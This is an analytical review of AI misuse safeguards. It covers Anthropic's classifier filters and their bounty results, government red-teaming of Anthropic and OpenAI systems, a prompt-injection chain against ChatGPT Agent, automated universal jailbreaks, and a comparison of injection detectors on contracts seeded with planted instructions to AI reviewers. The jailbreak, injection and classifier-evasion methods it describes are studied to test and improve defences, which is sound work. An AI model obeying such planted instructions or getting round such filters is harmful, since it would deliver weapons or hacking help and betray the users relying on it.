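Anthropic calls its filters Constitutional Classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which has two classifiers. One screens the user's message. The other screens the answer as the model writes it, estimating after each token how likely the full answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer.

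The "constitution" is a list of the kinds of content that the guards should allow or block. The example in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. A model without refusal training writes requests and answers for each category on the list. Anthropic then translates and rewords these, puts them in the form of known jailbreaks, and trains the guards on the results along with harmless requests from contractors. To cover a new danger, Anthropic can add a category and generate examples without waiting for real attacks.

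Sharma and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as a way of prompting that reliably gets detailed harmful answers to the vast majority of questions in a field. They focus on these because making a weapon takes many steps, and a beginner who needs help with all of them can't tell a right answer from a wrong one. In their simplified model, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If a project has ten steps and the chances are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers to all ten is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%.

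Real steps aren't independent, since a jailbreak that works on one question is more likely to work on the next. The argument also applies only to beginners, because a trained chemist stuck on one step needs only one answer. Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had made a single universal jailbreak the goal, because a jailbreak that worked on some of the questions would also have exposed a worrying gap.

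### Automated tests and a prototype that refused 44% of traffic

Anthropic's best-known figures come from 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak attempts on questions about chemical weapons. The filters cut the success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which is small enough to be chance. They also increased the computing power needed by 23.7%.

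A drop from 86% to 4.4% is far too large to be an accident, but the test was static. Sharma and colleagues included kinds of attack absent from the training data. However, they set the guards' thresholds to catch as many attacks as possible in their jailbreak dataset, apparently the same one they used for the test, so the 4.4% is probably a little too low. Refusals also rose more noticeably on harmless questions about chemistry, which the overall refusal figure doesn't show.

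Anthropic had already had people attack an earlier prototype in a bounty programme run through HackerOne, a company that organizes such programmes. It invited 405 of 800 applicants to find one jailbreak that would get answers to ten questions about weapons. About 183 actively took part over two months, and none got answers to all ten. Anthropic estimates that they spent 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). It offered up to $15,000 per report and paid $95,000 in all.

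But this prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's chat site, and no company could sell a product that refused so much. The bounty therefore showed that a very strict filter can withstand attacks, but left open whether a usable one can.

The result also depends on the scoring. An answer counted as a success if a grading model found that it had at least half as much relevant detail as an unguarded model's answer. By that standard, nine of the 113 reports succeeded on more than six questions. When Sharma and colleagues required about as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report succeeded on more than five, and the best participant managed six across all their reports. The looser count overstates the danger if, as Sharma and colleagues say, the most successful participants mainly exploited the grader and many of their high-scoring answers would have been much less useful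 than an unguarded model's.

One report at first looked like a universal jailbreak, but it turned out to result from a bug that let through up to 128 more tokens after the output guard flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues don't count this as a break, because the classifier had flagged the answer. That is reasonable in a paper about classifiers, but it should count as a break for anyone who wants to know whether the safeguard worked, because the harmful text reached the user.

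### A public challenge that four entrants completed

In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of the filter for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons. The challenge drew 339 participants, who spent about 3,700 hours and had more than 300,000 exchanges with the model. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one had used a universal jailbreak and another a borderline one, and that the other two did not meet its criteria. It paid the four $55,000 in total.

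The five days of resistance are less impressive than they sound, because Anthropic offered no prize until the third day. It then announced $10,000 for the first entrant to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. The first successes came about three days later.

Anthropic points out that the challenge was in some ways easier than a real attack. An automatic grader immediately told participants whether an answer was good enough, whereas a would-be poisoner would have to test the instructions. Anthropic also left the filter unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have monitored users who kept triggering it and fixed the weaknesses those users found. These points are fair, but participants averaged only about 11 hours each, and a determined attacker could spend months.

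### The January 2026 redesign

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a new version in which one guard checks the question and answer together. The old version's main weakness was that separate guards checked them, so an attacker could make each look harmless on its own.

That guard used a lot of compute, so Anthropic put a probe in front of it. The probe applies a simple formula to numbers that Claude already computes while writing an answer, so it can screen everything with almost no extra compute. It sends about 5.5% of traffic on to the guard, and the system then decides by a weighted average of the two scores. The combination is stronger than either part alone because the probe's scores correlate less closely with the guard's than a second ordinary guard's scores do.

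Anthropic tested four versions of its misuse filters in bounty programmes with top rewards of $25,000 to $35,000. It classed an attack as a "high-risk vulnerability" if the attack got answers to more than five of eight questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer.

| Version | Attempts | High-risk breaks | Breaks that answered all eight | Relative computing cost | Real traffic refused |
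|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation, rebuilt | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One guard reading both sides | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two guards in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final version, with the probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is the lower cost. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final version adds about 1% to the cost of running the model, compared with 23.7% for the original.

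The evidence that the final version is harder to break is weaker. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts on it and found one high-risk break, or 0.005 per thousand attempts, the lowest rate of the four. But if it were as easy to break as the first generation, that many attempts would produce 3.7 breaks on average, with a 12% chance of one or none. If it were only as strong as the version with two guards in sequence, that chance would be nearly half. The design is probably better, since it closes a known gap, but the bounty results alone don't establish that.

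The rules changed too. For the last two versions, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and showed participants sample questions with the grading criteria, which should have helped them. It also moved reward money from partial attacks to universal ones, so someone with an attack that worked on six questions had less reason to submit it. That could have lowered the count of high-risk breaks even if the filter had stayed the same.

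Anthropic's statement that nobody found a universal jailbreak in the final version also depends on the definition. In a footnote, Cunningham and colleagues describe a universal jailbreak as one that consistently works on a majority of the target questions. The one high-risk break worked on at least six of the eight questions, so it appears to be universal by that description, but they counted a jailbreak as universal only if it worked on all eight.

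According to another footnote, the bounty for the version with two guards in sequence also produced no attack that answered all eight questions, but experts working outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort. The zero in the table therefore meant only that the bounty's participants had not found a universal jailbreak, and the same may be true of the zero for the final version.

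Anthropic also reports an 87% drop in refusals of harmless queries, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The 0.38% is the 2025 figure that could have been due to chance. Anthropic later rebuilt the first-generation system and found that it refused 0.073% on real traffic, so the like-for-like drop is closer to a third. The final version refuses slightly more than the two versions before it. All these rates are so low that few customers would notice the difference.

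### What the government testers could see

Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have also tested the filters. They had far more access than the bounty hunters. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company gave them prototypes before release, models ranging from completely unprotected to fully guarded, descriptions of the safeguards' design, records of known weaknesses, and content policies that listed specific prohibited requests. It also let them see the classifiers' scores during their attacks.

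OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) lists similar access for AISI's work on biological misuse. OpenAI gave AISI unreleased prototypes, models with some protections removed, and its internal policy on the subject. It also let AISI read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations, and switched off individual protections and account bans so that AISI could test parts of the safeguards separately.

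This access makes testing much more efficient. A tester with an unguarded model knows what a full answer looks like and can develop an attack in stages, first without the filter and then with it. Testers can also tell from a visible score whether a failed attempt came close, which they couldn't learn from a plain refusal. An ordinary criminal without this help might take much longer to find the same weakness.

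### What they found at Anthropic

Anthropic's account gives five examples of what the two institutes found in successive versions of Constitutional Classifiers, some before release and some after.

| Weakness | Anthropic's response |
|---|---|
| Text that misled the classifier itself into approving harmful content | Patched it |
| A universal jailbreak that standard detection missed | Restructured the safeguard |
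| Harmful requests in disguised form | Improved detection of disguised content |
| Universal jailbreaks tailored to Anthropic's particular defences | Made targeted changes to the filters |
| An automated system that developed a weak jailbreak into a universal one | Was using the result to improve the filters |

The second row is the best evidence that the testing was worthwhile. Anthropic concluded that its design was at fault, when it could have patched a single attack and left the underlying weakness alone. By September 2025 the institutes, which had months, inside knowledge and specialist staff, had found several universal jailbreaks. The 339 participants in the public bounty challenge, most of whom had a few evenings, had found one, or two with the borderline case.

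It is harder to tell how much of the January redesign Anthropic owes to the government testers. Cunningham and colleagues, who all work at Anthropic, credit "our additional testing" with finding the old system's two main weaknesses. One of the two closely matches a class of weakness that Anthropic had credited to the government testers four months earlier. Cunningham and colleagues thank both institutes for red teaming but don't say what the institutes found. Several groups may well have found the same weakness, but someone who read only the paper would conclude that Anthropic's own testing had been enough.

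### Two flaws in ChatGPT Agent

CAISI's work for OpenAI was about hijacking rather than weapons. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer and websites for the user, and attacked the released version in July 2025. It found two security flaws that, under certain circumstances, could have let a sophisticated attacker remotely control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on other websites where the user was logged in.

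At first CAISI thought attackers couldn't use the flaws because of other protections in the product. It then got past those protections by combining the flaws with an attack that hijacks the agent. The full chain worked about half the time. OpenAI doesn't say how many attempts that figure is based on, but even a much lower rate would matter for an attack this serious. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI's report.

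OpenAI doesn't explain why its own testing had missed the flaws. The most likely reason is that the attack required expertise in both conventional software security and prompt injection. A conventional security engineer who found the flaws might have decided they were unexploitable and stopped, as CAISI nearly did, and someone testing the model for prompt injection might never have looked for ordinary software bugs. This explanation fits OpenAI's statement that finding the attack chain took methods from both fields. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* says that OpenAI's engineers first believed the flaws were unexploitable. That would suggest OpenAI dismissed a warning, but its own post attributes the belief to CAISI.

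### GPT-5's biological safeguards

AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The two teams met about once a week. AISI would attack a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and AISI would adapt its attacks to the new version.

AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led OpenAI to retrain its classifiers, and others led it to change the product or how it enforced its policies. AISI found universal jailbreaks against the monitoring models, both by hand and with automated tools, and OpenAI used these to improve the monitors and measure the improvement. AISI also found configuration errors that let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation. Testing the classifier alone would not have revealed these errors or the 128-token bug in Anthropic's bounty.

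OpenAI reports AISI's view that the full system became substantially stronger. By the end of the most intensive period, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off so many alarms during development that OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary user before they succeeded. This is more useful than a claim that nobody got through, because readers can see what the defence depends on. The defence works only if OpenAI reads the alarms and banned users can't easily return with new accounts. OpenAI also reports more than 5,000 hours of other testing in three campaigns, but it doesn't say how many of AISI's findings those campaigns had missed.

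### An automated attack on both companies' filters

In February 2026, AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported that an automated method had defeated both companies' filters. In its tests, answers to harmful biology questions scored 68% on average against Constitutional Classifiers and 75.6% against GPT-5's input filter.

These scores measure how much specific technical detail the answers contained, so a score of 68% doesn't mean that 68% of attempts succeeded. The score for Anthropic's filter was 25.5% before AISI added basic prompting to get fuller answers. Anthropic confirmed that the attack would have met the standard for a universal jailbreak in its bounty programme. AISI's article doesn't say whether the target was the original filter or the January redesign.

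The attack took AISI months to develop, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with AISI's help. Anthropic designed its filter mainly to stop less skilled people, so the attack doesn't show that the filter fails at its main purpose. AISI used OpenAI accounts that were exempt from bans, and says repeated flags would probably get a normal account banned. Both companies have since added specific countermeasures. AISI expects better classifiers alone to be a weak defense, and recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many conversations instead of judging each one separately.

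The article also gives context for the companies' zeros. AISI writes that it has developed successful jailbreaks against every model it has tried in two years of testing leading companies' safeguards, although some models have become much harder to break.

### Fable 5 and the cost of a narrow break

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with classifiers that block help with hacking. ITPro quotes the company as saying that a bounty programme had produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours, and that outside red-teaming organizations had found none either. CyberScoop noted at the time that Anthropic hadn't said whether anyone had found partial jailbreaks.

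A thousand hours without a universal jailbreak is weak evidence by itself. The public challenge of 2025 produced one clear universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours. At that rate, 1,000 hours would pass without one about three-quarters of the time. The comparison is rough because the subject and participants differed. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives stronger evidence. It reports that the US government, AISI, several private organizations and Anthropic's own staff had together spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak.

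Three days after the release, the US government barred foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic suspended it for everyone because it couldn't check nationalities quickly enough. The government was responding to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed the safeguards and had the model identify some software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the break was minor, because less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities and every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration.

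If Anthropic's retest is right, the report revealed no special danger. But Anthropic had tested for universal jailbreaks, and the government acted on a narrow one. A company can therefore pass its own test honestly and still fail the standard of an authority that can shut the product down.

The government lifted the restriction on June 30, after Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic gives no result for new variants of the attack, whereas Apollo tested the repair to auto mode on a held-out set. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding, and Anthropic doesn't say how many more.

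Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 11 jailbreaks already known to 0DIN, an outside firm that runs its own AI bounty programme, worked on Fable 5 on its first day. 0DIN counted 91 for Opus 4.8 and 130 for Opus 4.7. The firm has a commercial interest in jailbreaks seeming common, and the suspension cut its testing short. Still, its figures support Anthropic's claim that the safeguards had improved and are consistent with there being no universal jailbreak.

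Some claims by uninvited testers are also wrong, or at least weaker than they look. Kovacs, a journalist at SecurityWeek, reports that Anthropic examined one researcher's examples and concluded that some had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. This is Anthropic's account, and it conflicts with the researcher's. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, a member of AISI's red team says that breaking these systems looks very easy on Twitter and may look really hard in companies' papers.

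Anthropic has since proposed a severity scale, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Anthropic would score a cybersecurity jailbreak on how much it adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily they can find it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores zero regardless of the other factors. The Amazon report would presumably have scored at or near zero by Anthropic's account. A shared scale would be better than arguing about the word "universal", and the draft rules let a reviewer raise the calculated level but never lower it. But if the company that built the safeguard also does the scoring, its opinion of what attackers can already do will decide many cases.

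### AISI's principles for evaluating safeguards

AISI had published a more general procedure in February 2025, after consulting developers. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* has five steps for a company that wants to show that its safeguards against misuse are good enough:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers the company has in mind, and what it assumes about them.
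2. Describe the planned safeguards, including those that control what the system does, those that control who can use it, and those that keep the others effective over time.
3. Gather evidence, for example from red teams, static tests and automated attacks, and have third parties either produce some of it or assess the company's own.
4. Plan regular reassessments, since new jailbreaks can make an old result worthless.
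5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and write down why.

AISI also sees value in having outsiders critique the final justification and in publishing a redacted version. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* followed in May 2025 with a worked example of such a justification.

The first step would have helped with Fable 5. Anthropic had said publicly that it expected narrow jailbreaks and was trying to prevent universal ones, but the government evidently wanted more. The fifth step is weaker because it leaves the decision with the developer. Outsiders can criticize the developer's reasoning if the developer shares it, but the procedure doesn't let them overrule the decision. AISI only recommends these steps, and they give it no power to demand evidence.

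### What inside access costs

The two institutes have access because the companies agree to it. In September 2026, Ticong reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that AISI had not been able to test Mythos 5.1 before its release, although it had tested Mythos 5, and asked why the newer model was different. A tester that depends on a company's permission has some reason to avoid embarrassing that company. There is no direct evidence that either institute has softened a finding for this reason, and the companies have a reason to keep granting access, since the testing has improved their products.

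The more visible drawback is that the public learns most of the results from the companies. When Anthropic and OpenAI published their accounts in September 2025, AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* contained no findings of its own and referred readers to the companies' posts. The companies are candid about several serious failures, but they describe nearly every weakness together with its fix, and they omit how many attempts the testers made, how long each break took, and whether any weaknesses remained open. Readers can therefore learn that the filters improved, but not how well they now work.

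The situation is worse in the United States, where officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations of AI models, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. When Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", readers therefore had only Anthropic's summary. That summary may be accurate, but Anthropic was paraphrasing an evaluation of its own product on the day the government let it back on the market.

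AISI's February 2026 attack is the main evidence on the other side. AISI published it under its own name, with scores that embarrassed two companies whose cooperation it needs. It showed the companies the results first and withheld details that would help an attacker, as security researchers usually do. However, the attack needed little of the confidential access the companies had provided, so AISI may have been freer to publish it than the findings from its joint work.

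Since the suspension of Fable 5, Anthropic has promised US government testers earlier access to models and safeguards, help from its staff, and a substantial allocation of computing power. This should lead to better tests, though it also means the tested company will supply some of the testers' resources. The promises don't mention publishing results. The institutes could keep the details of their attacks secret and still publish, for each test, which version they attacked, how long they spent, what access they had, and whether they got past the safeguards.

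## In-house detectors compared with bought and free ones

Anthropic and OpenAI built filters for their own models. A company that only uses such models can also choose from dozens of ready-made guards, some for sale and others free to download. In November 2026 Ivo, which sells AI software for reviewing contracts, compared eleven free guards with one of its own and found its own far better. Ivo's guard probably is better for Ivo's contracts, but Ivo wrote the attacks used in the comparison, and other makers who publish comparisons give their own guards similar advantages.

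### Eleven guards on 1,193 contracts

Contract-review software like Ivo's answers questions such as whether a contract promises a certain level of service. The other side in the deal often wrote the contract, so it could add a sentence telling an AI reviewer to record the wrong answer. *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (Heimann, Taylor and Jacob, 2026), written by three Ivo employees, tested whether guards would detect such sentences. It used 683 confidential contracts from Ivo's reviews and 510 public ones that companies had filed with the US securities regulator.

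Most of the guards read about 512 tokens at a time, roughly a page, so the researchers cut each contract into pieces and counted the contract as flagged if any piece scored above 0.5, the vendors' default threshold. The median contract had 13 pieces. A guard that wrongly flags 1% of pieces would wrongly flag about 12% of contracts that long, if its errors are independent.

To measure detection, the researchers wrote nine attack sentences and inserted each one into 60 contracts from each set. They compared a guard's scores for the same contract with and without the inserted sentence. The paired score is the chance that the altered version scores higher, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Without this pairing, the results would mostly have reflected which contracts were in the test. For the guard ProtectAI v2, the choice of contract explained 97.6% of the variation in scores on the private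 set, and the choice of inserted sentence explained none.

The researchers also inserted two harmless texts as controls. One was an ordinary clause about sending notices, and the other asked any AI reviewer to mention the contract's effective date. If a guard reacts to these as strongly as to the attacks, it is only detecting that someone edited the contract.

| Guard | Private contracts wrongly flagged (of 683) | Public contracts wrongly flagged (of 510) | Paired score, attacks (private) | Paired score, harmless insertions (private) |
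|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 631 (92.4%) | 510 (100%) | 0.68 | 0.35 |
| deepset | 624 (91.4%) | 510 (100%) | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| TestSavant | 537 (78.6%) | 398 (78.0%) | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| ProtectAI v2 | 414 (60.6%) | 217 (42.5%) | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 119 (17.4%) | 31 (6.1%) | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Horizon Labs | 105 (15.4%) | 60 (11.8%) | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| PIGuard | 59 (8.6%) | 61 (12.0%) | 0.70 | 0.53 |
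| Wolf Defender | 34 (5.0%) | 21 (4.1%) | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger) | 7 (1.0%) | 1 (0.2%) | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| ProtectAI v1 | 4 (0.6%) | 12 (2.4%) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (smaller) | 0 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Five-rule text search | 2 (0.3%) | 0 | not applicable | not applicable |

A legal team using DistilBERT would have had to read 631 false alarms. But the two worst guards aren't representative of the market. Both give nearly the maximum score to almost any contract passage longer than about 20 tokens, so they would fail on most documents. Liu had left deepset's guard out of a comparison because it flagged every harmless piece of software documentation, and anyone who tried it for an afternoon would have rejected it.

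The smaller Prompt Guard 2 raised no false alarms because it hardly reacted to anything. Even with its threshold set to allow 1% false positives, it caught only 2 of 540 altered private contracts. The guard that Horizon Labs trained on injections in documents was the best of the eleven at detecting attacks. It also reacted strongly to the harmless insertions, so much of its apparent skill is in detecting edits.

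The last row of the table is a text search for five patterns of stock phrases from published injections. It caught two of the nine attack sentences, or 22%. No guard both caught more and raised fewer false alarms. At 1% false positives, Horizon Labs' guard caught 38% of the altered private contracts and the larger Prompt Guard 2 caught 21%. This is a poor result for the guards, but the 22% depends more on how the test was written than on how well text searches work. The same people wrote the patterns and the attacks, and two of their nine attacks use a stock phrase. If four had used one, the search would have caught 44%.

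### Ivo's own guard

Ivo's guard is Claude with written instructions. Claude gets one excerpt at a time and decides whether someone planted text in it to manipulate an automated reader. The instructions define manipulation by a two-part test, based on whom an instruction in the excerpt is aimed at and what effect it would have.

With Claude Opus 4.8, the guard had a paired score of 1.00 on both sets of contracts and flagged no clean contract. The cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.98 on the private set and 0.97 on the public one, but flagged about 80% of the contracts that contained the harmless request for a date.

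Heimann and colleagues then combined the two models, so that Haiku reads everything and Opus rechecks only what Haiku flags. On the private contracts, the combination caught 90% of the attacks and flagged none of the clean contracts or those with the harmless request. The second stage of Claude Code's auto mode had let more dangerous actions through, but here Opus dismissed none of the attacks that Haiku had flagged. It still can't catch an attack that Haiku misses.

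The recheck added 0.02 cents per contract at list prices, or $20 for 100,000 contracts, and the two-stage version cost less than a sixth as much as using Opus for everything. These costs are for clean contracts, which Haiku seldom flags. If harmless instructions to AI reviewers became common in contracts, Opus would have more to recheck and the cost would rise.

The Claude models also caught some sentences that give no instruction and only claim that lawyers have already settled the question. The eleven guards missed nearly all of these. Their makers had not designed them to catch such claims, so the result is more a reason for Ivo to want something else than a failure of the guards.

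### What favoured Ivo's guard

Ivo's employees wrote the attacks, the harmless controls and the instructions for Claude, the guard that won. Claude's biggest advantage was that its instructions included a test for applying Ivo's definition of an attack, under which a request to mention the effective date is harmless. The other guards had no such instructions. Their makers could reasonably argue that a guard should flag any instruction to the AI in a document from the other side, and some lawyers would want to know about such an instruction.

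As a precaution, Heimann and colleagues had another company's model, GPT-6 Astra Light, write 48 more attacks, each paired with a harmless counterpart, without seeing the originals. Most guards did about as well on these as on the originals, but PIGuard and ProtectAI v1 did much worse, which suggests that they had relied on particular wording. The researchers also had a third company's model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, sort the items without seeing the original labels or Ivo's two-part test, and its answers matched 91.7% of the labels. So Ivo's line between harmful and harmless isn't peculiar to Ivo, although GPT-6 Astra Light still followed Ivo's descriptions of the two categories when it wrote its items.

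The false positive rates for the two Claude models probably rest on far fewer contracts than the others, though the paper describes all these rates as covering every contract in each set. Every other rate in the paper's main results corresponds to a whole number of contracts out of 683 or 510. Haiku's rates of 1.67% and 5.00% would mean 11.4 contracts out of 683 and 25.5 out of 510. They match 1 in 60 and 3 in 60, and the detection tests used 60 contracts.

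With 3 false alarms in 60 contracts, Haiku's true rate on public contracts could be from about 1% to 14%, a range that includes Horizon Labs' 11.8%. If Opus also ran on 60, its true rate could be as high as 5% by the 3/n rule, even though it raised no false alarms. A firm that reviews 1,000 contracts a month could then get up to 50 false alarms. Opus still raises fewer false alarms than Horizon Labs' guard, because a guard with a 15% false positive rate would almost never pass 60 clean contracts in a row. Opus catches many more attacks than the larger Prompt Guard 2, but whether it also raises fewer false alarms is unknown.

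Better thresholds than the defaults would not have made the guards perform well on this test. With a higher threshold, Horizon Labs' guard would have wrongly flagged fewer than the 105 contracts it did. But when each guard could flag only 1% of clean contracts, the best detection rate on the private set was 38%.

A few numbers in the paper are inconsistent. The best ready-made guard's paired score is 0.814 in the text but 0.898 in the results. An alternative version of Ivo's guard, which flags a contract only when Haiku is at least 95% confident, has a false positive rate of 0.53%, which doesn't correspond to a whole number of contracts out of either 60 or 683. Wolf Defender passes 57 of the 60 unaltered private contracts in one analysis but only 20 of the same contracts in another, and Horizon Labs' count falls from 46 to 37. These two guards process longer pieces than the others, so the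 researchers may have split the contracts differently the second time.

The second analysis tested the guards with attacks on a different review question, about confidentiality. ProtectAI v2's paired score rose from 0.37 to 0.77, and deepset's fell from 0.83 to 0.63. A change of topic can shift a guard's score this much, so nine attack sentences are too few to rank the guards reliably.

The study also measures only whether a guard detects an inserted sentence, not whether the sentence would have changed Ivo's review. If the reviewing model already ignores most such instructions, a guard adds little. Nobody tried to write a sentence specifically to get past Claude, although Nasr and colleagues had beaten every guard they attacked that way.

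Even so, the gap between 90% and 38% is large and would probably remain in a fairer test. Ivo had good reason to prefer its own guard for contracts. Its broader finding, that none of the eleven is usable for this job, is also convincing for the nine attacks it tried.

### Whose guard wins on whose test

Such advantages are common in other guard papers from 2026. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) and *GuardNet* (Neves, da Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026) describe guards built at companies. *Semalith v1.4* (Addagada, 2026) describes one by an independent developer, and *Gate AI* (2026) covers a commercial guard called Gate. Liu, by contrast, has no guard to promote.

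| Tester | Test | First place | Tester's own guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heimann and colleagues | Their own attacks in contracts | Ivo's guard | First |
| Oblakov and colleagues | Two of their own Russian-language test sets | HiveTraceGuard-Pro | First of 15 |
| Oblakov and colleagues | 16 groups of public benchmarks | A rival | Fifth of 35 |
| Neves and colleagues | Their own 50 items | ProtectAI v2 | Behind ProtectAI v2 |
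| Neves and colleagues | 200 public items | Mistral 7B, a general model | Third of eight |
| Addagada | 7 prompt injection tests | Semalith, on all 7 | First of two |
| Addagada | 6 general-harm tests | Llama Guard 3, on 5 | Second of two on 5 |
| *Gate AI* | 15 public datasets | Gate, on 8 | First on 8 |
| Liu | Two agent benchmarks | Horizon Labs | None |

A handful of papers can't establish how much developers' own benchmarks usually favor their guards, particularly since companies have little reason to publish a comparison that their guard loses badly. The best measurement in the table comes from Oblakov and colleagues, whose guard ranked third of 35 overall across 19 groups of benchmarks, including three they had written themselves. Without those three groups, it drops to fifth. That is a modest advantage, and the researchers deserve credit for reporting it. Their guard came first on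 the Russian injection set, with 99.9% detection, but that result is weaker evidence because at least 27.1% of the set overlaps with the guard's training data.

Addagada's advantage at spotting injections comes from the choice of comparison, because Llama Guard 3 filters harmful content in general and isn't designed to detect injections. A comparison with Prompt Guard 2 would have been more informative, but Addagada dismisses that guard because it flagged 96% of the harmless tasks in one agent benchmark. Liu found that the larger version flagged 0.6% of harmless tool outputs from another benchmark, and Ivo measured a false positive rate of 1.0% on contracts. The agent benchmark may contain tasks that are unusually likely to trigger the guard, but Addagada's copy could also have been set up wrongly, given how wide the gap is.

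Neves and colleagues misread a rival's result in a different way. ProtectAI v2 got a perfect F1 score on their 50 items and zero on the 200 public ones, which they take as evidence that it had memorized public attacks. A simpler explanation is that the 200 items test whether a guard recognizes harmful requests, while ProtectAI v2 looks for injections. Fomin found that it caught none of the harmful requests in a much larger collection. GuardNet's own F1 on the 200 items was 0.714, not much above the 0.667 a guard would score by flagging every item, since half of them are harmful.

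An author's first test of a detector can also fail to predict the results of their next one. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) describes a detector that looks for sudden changes in writing style. Its F1 was 1.000 on documents that Munirathinam had generated for the project, but 0.000 on 50 later documents that were not used to design it. Munirathinam had listed self-evaluation as a limitation, and the second test shows that the concern was justified.

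Horizon Labs' guard has the most convincing record because people outside the company tested it. Liu, who had no stake in the outcome, and Ivo's researchers, who had some reason to want every rival to do badly, both found it the best ready-made guard at catching attacks.

Liu's results also show that a prompted general model doesn't always do best. Liu gave two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the user's request and a tool output and asked whether the output was trying to make the assistant do something else. At a 1% false positive rate, they caught 57% and 55% of the injections on AgentDojo, compared with 82% for Horizon Labs' guard. Claude Opus is a far stronger model, which probably explains much of the difference from Ivo's result. The wording of the instructions may also explain some of it. Fomin tried four sets of instructions with one Llama model, which caught between 11%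 and 93% of the injections in outside material. The wording that caught 93% also flagged 91% of the harmless emails in one collection. A company that writes its own instructions can therefore get very different results from the same model.

### Guards that change places

The best guard on one kind of text is often poor on another. The next table combines results from Liu and from Heimann and colleagues. In each test, the guard was allowed to wrongly flag 1% of harmless items. τ-bench simulates customer service for a shop and an airline, and BIPIA hides instructions in emails, tables and answers about code.

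| Guard | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA | Ivo's private contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon Labs | 82.2% | 100% | 37.7% | 38.0% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% | 2.8% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% | 21.3% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% | 4.6% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% | 0% |

The contract figures are for whole documents, which have more chances to set off a false alarm, so they should be lower than the rest. That doesn't explain why PIGuard ranks first of the five on BIPIA but fourth on AgentDojo. Liu found 1,116 BIPIA inputs, including their emails and tables, in PIGuard's published training data. The attacks in Liu's test weren't among them, but they came from the same generator and were placed in the same kinds of document. According to Liu, the company Mozilla.ai compared nine guards on BIPIA in 2025 and concluded that PIGuard detects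 such injections effectively. A reader who followed that conclusion when choosing a guard for an agent could have picked one that misses 98% of AgentDojo's attacks.

PIGuard's training data also included 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu inserted into τ-bench, but only as short prompts. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the cases that used those attacks and 55.8% of the cases that used the other nine. So the form of the surrounding text seems to matter more than whether the attack was in the training data. Horizon Labs had trained on attacks planted in documents and tool outputs, and Liu found none of the test attacks in the five public sources of agent and tool-output attacks used for its training set.

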